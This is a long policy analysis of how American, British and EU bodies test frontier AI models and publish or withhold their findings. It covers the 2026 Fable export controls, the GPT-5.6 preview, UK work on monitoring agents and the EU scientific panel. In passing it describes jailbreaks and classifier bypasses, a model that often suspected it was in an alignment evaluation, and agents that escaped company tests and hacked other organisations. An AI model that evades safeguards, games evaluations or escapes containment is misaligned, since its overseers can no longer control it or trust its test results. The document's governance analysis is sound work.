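Anthropic's comparison is useful, but weaker models' success at finding easy flaws doesn't rule out that the bypass might also get a model to find hard ones. A better test would apply the same bypass to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities at that level, although the company had an obvious interest in ending the controls. CAISI had the staff to run such a test independently, but if it ran one, the result is not public.

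The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected them to a suspicion that someone in China had used Mythos. That would be a stronger reason for export controls than a bypass that exposed minor bugs, but it would have little to do with CAISI's tests of the model.

### How the controls ended

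Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, and Fall held technical meetings with them and with administration officials. Talks reached an impasse on June 16. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned on July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its finding would count against the decision to impose the controls. But the finding isn't public, and the only account of it is Anthropic's one-line summary.

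The settlement also covered matters unrelated to the bypass. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for its research. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick credited the company with progress on the risks and a commitment to work on release standards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) found it unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government. When the controls ended, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

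### The GPT-5.6 preview

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24, before the model was public. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser formally asked OpenAI to limit the release. The government published no reason, but a source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

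The preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol started on June 26. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who could take part. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' names with the government, while Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, but accepted it as the quickest route to a broad launch.

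CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that the models would launch publicly on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), so it is unclear whether CAISI's tests prompted any of them.

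The White House denies making a release decision. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, though its wording supports only a narrower reading. OpenAI had agreed to the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that did not follow the order's process.

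This denial makes the episode harder to review than the Anthropic one. A letter imposing export controls has a signature and a legal basis, which a court or committee can examine. If OpenAI chose to wait 13 days, no official has to justify the delay or produce the finding behind it.

CAISI's work also became less visible in OpenAI's publications. OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each new model. In April, the system card for GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's hacking tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has sections for British tests but none for CAISI's. Officials may have extended the halt on public reports to company documents, the tests may have finished too late, or OpenAI may have chosen to leave out the results.

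The card also reports that British testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the testers, who had more access than a real attacker would, expected to find more. Officials had forced Fable offline over a bypass that its maker called narrow, yet they did not stop GPT-5.6 from launching. They may have thought GPT-5.6 was less dangerous, or trusted OpenAI more to respond. Without CAISI's findings on the two models, outsiders can't tell whether officials held both companies to the same standard.

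### Testing or bargaining

Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so the Fable controls were not based on a full evaluation. In that time, a competent team could reproduce a single bypass but not thoroughly measure how far it reached.

It is harder to explain why the controls then lasted 18 days. Training and testing a new classifier must have taken some of that time, but there is also good evidence of bargaining. Transformer describes a contest for influence in which Bessent and Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for more industry-friendly terms. Wingrove and Metz report that friction between the two sides fell because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which suggests that the review was not purely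 technical.

By June 27, several agencies had concluded that Fable could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). At least the last three days of the delay were therefore spent waiting for those two agencies. They may have been running their own tests or holding out for better terms. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, so its part in the delay is especially hard to interpret.

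Testing could explain the entire GPT-5.6 delay. OpenAI announced the broad launch 11 days after the preview began, which is within the one to two weeks UK AISI allows for manually probing a model. Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a full release a couple of weeks after the preview. That timetable is consistent with either a planned testing period or a political agreement to wait two weeks.

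The government could settle much of this by publishing when CAISI received each version, when it reported its results, and when officials approved the release. Those dates would not help an attacker. The evidence so far suggests that both testing and bargaining played a part in Anthropic's case, in unknown proportions, and supports no firm conclusion about OpenAI.

### Whether officials were right to decide this way

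Officials had a reasonable claim to make both decisions. A test can show that a bypass works, but not how much risk of cyberattack a country should accept in return for a useful product. Under the National Research Council's 1983 distinction between assessing and managing risk, that trade-off belongs to the people who manage risk. The officials may also have had intelligence that CAISI's testers lacked. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

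Even some critics accept part of this argument. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, condemns the secrecy and the lack of a statute but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Not all the appointees pushed for restriction. Bessent received Jassy's warning but later pressed for the models' return.

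Outsiders couldn't check the facts behind the decisions, which mattered more in Anthropic's case because officials had another possible motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought limits on their military use, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the controls were an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

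A published finding would have helped distinguish between those explanations. If CAISI had shown that the bypass unlocked Mythos's most advanced abilities, the suspicion of retaliation would have been much weaker. If it had shown that the bypass exposed only what cheaper models could already do, officials would have needed to give another reason, such as Chinese access. Keeping the technique secret did not rule out publication, because Anthropic described the results of its own tests on June 30 without printing the prompts.

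A court might have demanded the evidence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the export rules for models that people use over the internet. But a company losing customers every day has a strong incentive to negotiate rather than wait for a judgment. The company also had no statutory deadline, which some bills in Congress would create.

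Political appointees can make the final decision on a release and still publish the technical finding they relied on. There are good reasons to let them weigh security against commerce, but those reasons don't justify withholding a result that could be published safely. In June, appointees kept control of both the decision and the finding, and the only detailed public account of the evidence came from the company whose models they had restricted.

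### The Super Intelligence Force and outside auditors

The Super Intelligence Force, which followed a September accord at the White House, could bring some order to a disorderly process. Around ten officials and advisers were involved in the Fable affair, and Anthropic could not easily have known whose agreement would end it. If the force takes over such decisions, Congress could hold its leader, Clayton, responsible for them.

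It would also move them closer to the president. The force reports to Trump and to Wiles, who had already intervened in June. Clayton's main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, so a security objection would reach him more directly than a technical finding from CAISI, which is several levels down in another department.

The new arrangement also requires external auditors, who could provide the independent check that was missing in June. If they report only to the force, officials will get a second opinion but the public will still see only the decision. Allowing auditors to publish even a one-page summary of the version tested, the tests used and the main result would let Congress compare the finding with what officials did. The auditors' independence will depend partly on who chooses and pays them, because an auditor who relies on the force or a developer for the next contract has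 a reason to soften an unwelcome result.

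## How the UK AI Security Institute publishes its results

CAISI's public model reports in 2026 covered Chinese systems, but UK AISI continued to publish tests of the leading American ones. UK AISI's legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. Parliament has never passed an Act to establish it, and it is part of a government department under a minister, so it has no statutory duty to publish anything.

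When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the institute's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Burnham could do this by announcement because no Act says where the institute belongs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

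The institute's staff are civil servants and specialist hires from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. As civil servants, they must follow the Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010. The Code requires them to set out facts truthfully and not to ignore inconvenient facts when advising ministers. They must also not knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. If they think someone has asked them to break the Code, they can complain to an independent commission.

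The Code also forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, so it protects a finding's accuracy much better than its publication. A tester would breach the Code by changing a score on a minister's orders, but also by leaking a report that the minister had withheld. Ministers do not normally hire or dismiss civil servants themselves, so they would find it harder to remove a career director as abruptly as the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

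### Who approves a report

UK AISI has described its technical review of drafts, but neither it nor the government has published a rule on who gives final approval, whether ministers read a report before publication, or whether they may ask for changes. A 2008 order generally allows ministers no more than 24 hours' early access to official statistics, but it doesn't apply to tests of AI models.

Ministers' answers in Parliament add little detail. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, declined to give a running commentary, citing commercial and security sensitivities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official record, he added that the institute aims to publish results "where possible",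 but he did not say who decides when publication is possible.

The institute has also not published the rule on whether developers can insist on cuts to a public report. It used to keep the developers' identities secret too. When it published results on five models in May 2024, it called them red, purple, green, blue and yellow, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside knew whether the testers had used the latest versions. Customers could learn from those results that an unnamed model had weak safeguards, but not whether to stop using it. By 2026 the institute was naming the models in its main reports.

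The institute still keeps the names of some systems it tests private. In *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of their New York Times report, Satariano and Mozur describe watching four of its experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for security reasons. The instructions should clearly stay secret. Whether to name the chatbot is harder to decide, because doing so would warn customers but also tell attackers which system to try.

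No minister is publicly known to have changed or blocked one of the institute's findings. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a minister could do either without leaving a public trace.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's rules on scientific advice date from a dispute over drug policy. David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a group of outside experts whom ministers must by law consult. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the least serious of three legal categories, but the government moved it to class B. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy.

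Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt on October 30, arguing that he could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt's supporters replied that he had only described the evidence, and several members of the council resigned in protest. Both sides had a point, because Nutt had commented both on how harmful drugs are, which was a finding, and on their legal class, which is a decision.

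The government published its Principles of Scientific Advice in March 2010. Under the principles, advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish their research, and the government should not reject their advice before it is public. Ministers should explain decisions that depart from the advice. Advice should be public unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, such as national security. Advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect ministers' right to decide. Both sides should also avoid undermining mutual trust, but this requirement is so vague that Johnson could have used it against Nutt.

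They would give UK AISI only modest protection. They are mainly for independent advisers and expert committees, so they fit the outsiders who review the institute's work better than the testers it employs. The exception for national security could also cover many of the institute's findings on hacking and weapons.

### Mythos Preview: results in six days

The institute can publish quickly when nobody blocks it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the institute published its evaluation six days later. Satariano and Mozur report that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing. Anthropic had limited access to selected organisations, so the findings appeared before the public could use the model.

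In one group of tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, but a real intrusion needs many steps in sequence, so the testers also used the simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the network's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

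Mythos Preview failed the second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the testers did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. They also warned that their budget had held the scores down, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes. A well-funded attacker might get further. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) treated the evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model, and linked to Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them.

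The April report's numbers went out of date within about a month. In May the institute reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to a 100% success rate on the longest tasks in a narrower set of hacking tests, which made further progress hard to measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. The two new models beat even the faster trend. If a department had taken six weeks to clear the April report, it would have come out after the May results.

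The April report gives the number of attempts and the token budget, and it explains how the simulations differ from real networks. It doesn't state when the testers received the model, when they ran the tests, or whether Anthropic or a minister read the text before publication. Without those dates, the six days show how soon the public learned of the results but not how long the institute took to produce them.

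Ministers soon cited the institute's analysis in an open letter, published on April 16, that warned companies about AI-assisted hacking (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The government wanted businesses to improve their defences, and Anthropic had said the model was too dangerous for general release, so everyone who might have blocked publication had a reason to welcome it. The episode is good evidence of the institute's speed, but it doesn't show how ministers would handle a finding that embarrassed them or a company they hoped would invest in Britain.

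### The December report on monitoring

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) is more about monitoring AI agents than about any single model. Companies increasingly use these agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often have a second AI system watch them. This monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. The report uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular system doing harm.

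In May the institute predicted that the conditions for this kind of oversight would erode, and it then tracked them in its pre-deployment tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, found that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than expected.

In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, though the result doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The problem affects the institute's methods as much as the company's.

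The report came out on December 2, 23 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2. The institute published much faster in April, though the comparison is rough because the December report combines work on several models since May. Customers deciding whether to use Mythos 5.2 did not have the finding during those 23 days, but Anthropic may have, since the institute normally briefs developers privately.

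Two features of the paper suggest that the scientists had real freedom. It has eight named authors, who could object publicly, at some risk to their jobs, if an official changed their conclusions. They also acknowledge that one recent failure of an AI system happened during the institute's own testing, which a press office protecting the institute's reputation would probably have wanted to leave out.

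On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors while calling for an international agreement on AI before a parliamentary committee. The directors had sent him the letter a few days earlier (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

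The institute published the letter the same day because Burnham asked it to, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows. The public was better informed, but the decision was Burnham's, and the advice he released supported his own proposals. No statute would have required him to publish the letter if the directors had written that his plans were inadequate.

### Budgets, staff and influence

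Transformer argues that UK AISI has more influence than CAISI and says it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratio is based on about $15 million for CAISI this year, which includes its $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. That implies a UK AISI budget of a little under $90 million, or between eight and nine times CAISI's appropriation alone, so the other published ratio of about eight probably leaves out the loan.

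Satariano and Mozur report a much wider funding gap, with £360 million (about $480 million) for the UK institute and $10 million for CAISI. The British figure seems to cover several years, because spending it at under $90 million a year would take more than five years. They also count about 100 staff at the UK institute. If Transformer's ratio is right, CAISI has about 30.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the difference in testing capacity, because UK AISI also funds outside research and has reported more than £15 million in grants. But the gap may soon widen. In its 2026 Budget, Burnham's government announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It has not said how much of that the institute will receive.

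Transformer's best evidence that UK AISI has more influence than CAISI comes from the safety reports that companies publish with their models, since more money doesn't prove more influence. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, told Satariano and Mozur that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. This is practical influence, though CAISI may have found similar flaws that nobody published. The Trump administration was also considering vetting rules that partly resembled the British approach.

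The institute has had much less effect on whether models are released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though British testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards. The same testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable, but American officials still forced it offline. The institute probably has more influence than CAISI on safeguards and on its own government's policy. But when the two governments' interests diverged over Mythos and Fable, the US government made the decisions that mattered.

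### Access depends on companies and on Washington

MPs complained as early as 2024 that the institute depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment tests. The committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused.

The problem returned on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to the institute. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute later disclosed that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access. By late September, there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might both hold back new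 models, as Kelly (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes this to a reported White House request that the companies wait for an American review.

If those reports are right, American officials could prevent a British finding by restricting access to a model, without changing anything the institute writes. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and in October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue, but conceded that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

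The institute's dependence on goodwill could also lead it to soften what it publishes. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and its repeated reports of broken safeguards suggest otherwise. But outsiders cannot know what the institute chose not to report.

### Advisers and ministers

Jade Leung gave up her joint roles as the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her roles therefore still overlap between the institute and the prime minister's office, but less than before.

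An adviser in that position can make sure the prime minister hears about an alarming result. CAISI's directors have often lacked the access to do that. She may also have to defend policies that the result makes harder to justify. When Leung changed jobs, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for helping to establish AI Growth Zones, the government's scheme to attract data centres. Someone who works on both has a reason to worry about how a finding will affect investment, even if she never acts on that worry.

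Henry de Zoete, one of the current directors, also has a political past. He was a special adviser, the British term for a minister's political appointee, and later advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. He now works for a Labour government after serving Conservatives, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain his post. Still, neither his career nor Leung's fits a model in which technical staff produce findings and political staff only receive them. Britain's arrangement has one clear advantage over the informal White House line that AP reported at CAISI, which is that these roles and the move to the Cabinet Office are on the public record.

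Ministers have openly directed what the institute studies. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the staff as scientists who "are not politicians – nor should they be".

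Kyle described the staff fairly, but he was a politician deciding which questions the scientists should not study. When Sunak launched the institute in 2023, he included bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a technology and society research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

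Elected ministers have a good claim to set priorities for public money, and Kyle did so in a speech that critics could respond to. The institute also kept studying whether people might lose control of AI, which led to the December report on monitoring. But a narrower remit still keeps the institute from making some awkward findings.

### Proposals for a statute

Members of both Houses have asked the government to give the institute legal powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, replied in July 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the Lords much the same answer in October, when a member asked about binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a speaker in the Commons that December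 called for independent oversight and a "strengthened statutory remit" for the institute, and regretted that the government would not introduce an AI bill in that session.

Pressure to legislate grew in 2026 after AI agents escaped from companies' tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

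Parliament could protect the institute's findings by statute without giving it any power over companies. A short Act could name the official who approves reports, limit how far in advance ministers see them, and require a public notice whenever someone withholds one. The government's standard reply to calls for a statute is an argument against making the institute a regulator. That argument has some merit, because companies may share less with a body that can punish them, but it does not apply to an Act that only protects findings. Such an Act would not secure access to American models, which would need either an obligation on developers or an agreement with Washington.

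The law that created Nutt's council required ministers to consult it, but did not stop one of them from dismissing him as chair for what he had said in public. An Act that only put the institute's present functions into law would leave its director with as little protection as Nutt had.

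## The EU AI Office and its panel of independent experts

The European Union has put into law much of what Britain leaves to ministers' discretion. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about those models, test them and restrict their sale. National governments nominate the commissioners who lead the Commission, and the European Parliament votes on them as a group, so they are political appointees even though they serve fixed terms.

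The AI Office employs the technical staff and is part of the Commission. The office answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and the Commission takes the binding decisions. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model.

### Who appoints the experts, and who can remove them

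Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists the panel's main tasks as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting national regulators. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

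The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts after a public call, for renewable two-year terms, and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. During their terms, experts may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment at a developer is allowed, and one member, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in 2024.

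The Commission may dismiss a panel member who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality. Disagreeing with the Commission is not a ground for dismissal, so members have some protection from removal that no law gives the director of CAISI. The protection is limited because the Commission decides whether a member has broken the rules, and it doesn't have to explain why it hasn't renewed a member's term.

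The AI Office also helps run the panel. It provides the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's in-house science service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission picks the members who work on each task. The panel can start preparing an alert without permission, but the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts investigating a suspect model on their own initiative would work unpaid.

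Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission still listed him as a member of the expert panel in November. If he keeps both roles, he could vote to send the office an alert and then advise it on how to respond.

### What the Commission must do with an alert

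The panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical developer, already sells its model in Europe, and a few panel members suspect that the model can take over corporate networks. To issue an alert, they need a majority of the whole panel, currently 31 of 60 members.

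They may also need information that only Larch has. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, and the panel can ask it to do so if a third of the members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If Larch's documents arrive, only the expert leading the task and two contributors may see them. The other 57 members would have to vote on the alert based on whatever those three could tell them.

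Once the panel has sent a complete alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, though it can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, which reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text in the European Commission's *Article 90* is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

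Under the 2025 regulation, the office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and it must regularly report such requests to the Board. It has neither duty when it closes an alert. If a majority of the panel warned that Larch's model was dangerous, the office would therefore not have to explain its inaction to the panel or tell the member states that the warning existed.

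### Testing and restricting a model

To pursue the alert, the office can demand documents and then, after consulting the Board, test the model under Article 92. It may test the model if it cannot tell from the documents whether a company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its purpose and reasons. Larch could decline an American or British test, but refusing one in the EU could bring a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

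*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how much access the European Commission can demand from an AI developer. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't track what the testers do. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, including members of the panel. The developer can object to an expert's independence, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves correct.

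Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if testing has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets it keep a model off the market before a full investigation if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission could therefore act quickly, as Lutnick did against Fable, but unlike him it would have to identify an infringement.

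Commissioners considering such a step must also think about the EU's relations with the United States, where most of these companies are based. They can reasonably weigh those relations when deciding whether to restrict a model. But the same concern could also influence whether the office tests a model at all, because the officials who would order the test work for the Commission too.

### What the public would learn

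Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Under the 2025 regulation, the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover a report that would start a trade dispute.

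Alerts are not on the list of documents the secretariat must publish. An alert might count as an opinion, since warning of risks is one of the panel's tasks, but the Commission could argue that it left alerts out on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on scientific panel of experts* had proposed adding them, with identifying details removed, but the Commission did not adopt that wording.

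Neither regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. If the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may disclose information that a company claims is confidential when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. A commissioner could therefore publish a result over some of a developer's objections, or withhold it without breaching any specific duty.

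Panel members who revealed a closed alert could be dismissed for breaching confidentiality. Outsiders can request documents under the EU's general access-to-documents law, but they would first need a reason to suspect that an alert existed. The law also has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission appointed the panel on June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This was almost a year after it had called for applicants and only two months before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2. An amendment to the Act entered into force on July 27. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying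 general-purpose model. The office remained part of the Commission.

By early October the EU had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, urged the Commission to guarantee the office "operational independence" as well as money and technical staff. The office then had about 125 employees. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier put the total at 140, with 40 working on safety. The Commission also hires outside testers, including METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models. The Irish Times (2026) reported that METR was helping regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight.

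The panel's first known contribution to enforcement was helping the AI Office write requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after Virkkunen held a special meeting with the panel on October 9. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the two companies had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew of them. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. At the second regular meeting, on November 23, the experts were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations and specific risks.

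No qualified alert is publicly known, and the Commission has not published the result of any evaluation under Article 92. This is weak evidence about the panel's independence, since the panel is only six months old and nobody has to announce an alert. The EU eventually tested Anthropic's Mythos, but The New Indian Express reports that the test came months after the American export controls, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur. It is unclear whether the test was a formal evaluation. The power to fine developers may not prevent another delay, because a company could face US penalties for giving Europeans the access that the EU demands.

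There is also a dispute over when the Act starts to apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules do not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the European market. Even if he is right, the office would have no right to test every model before launch, so it could easily reach its findings after the release decision.

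### The European Food Safety Authority and glyphosate

The EU separates findings from decisions more thoroughly in food safety. In 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis, it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as an agency outside the Commission. EFSA assesses risks, while the Commission and the member states decide what to allow. EFSA's management board appoints its director and the experts on its panels, although the Commission draws up the list of candidates for director and governments now nominate most of the board. The law requires EFSA to publish its opinions without delay, including any minority opinions. The Commission need not follow an opinion, but it cannot edit or withhold one.

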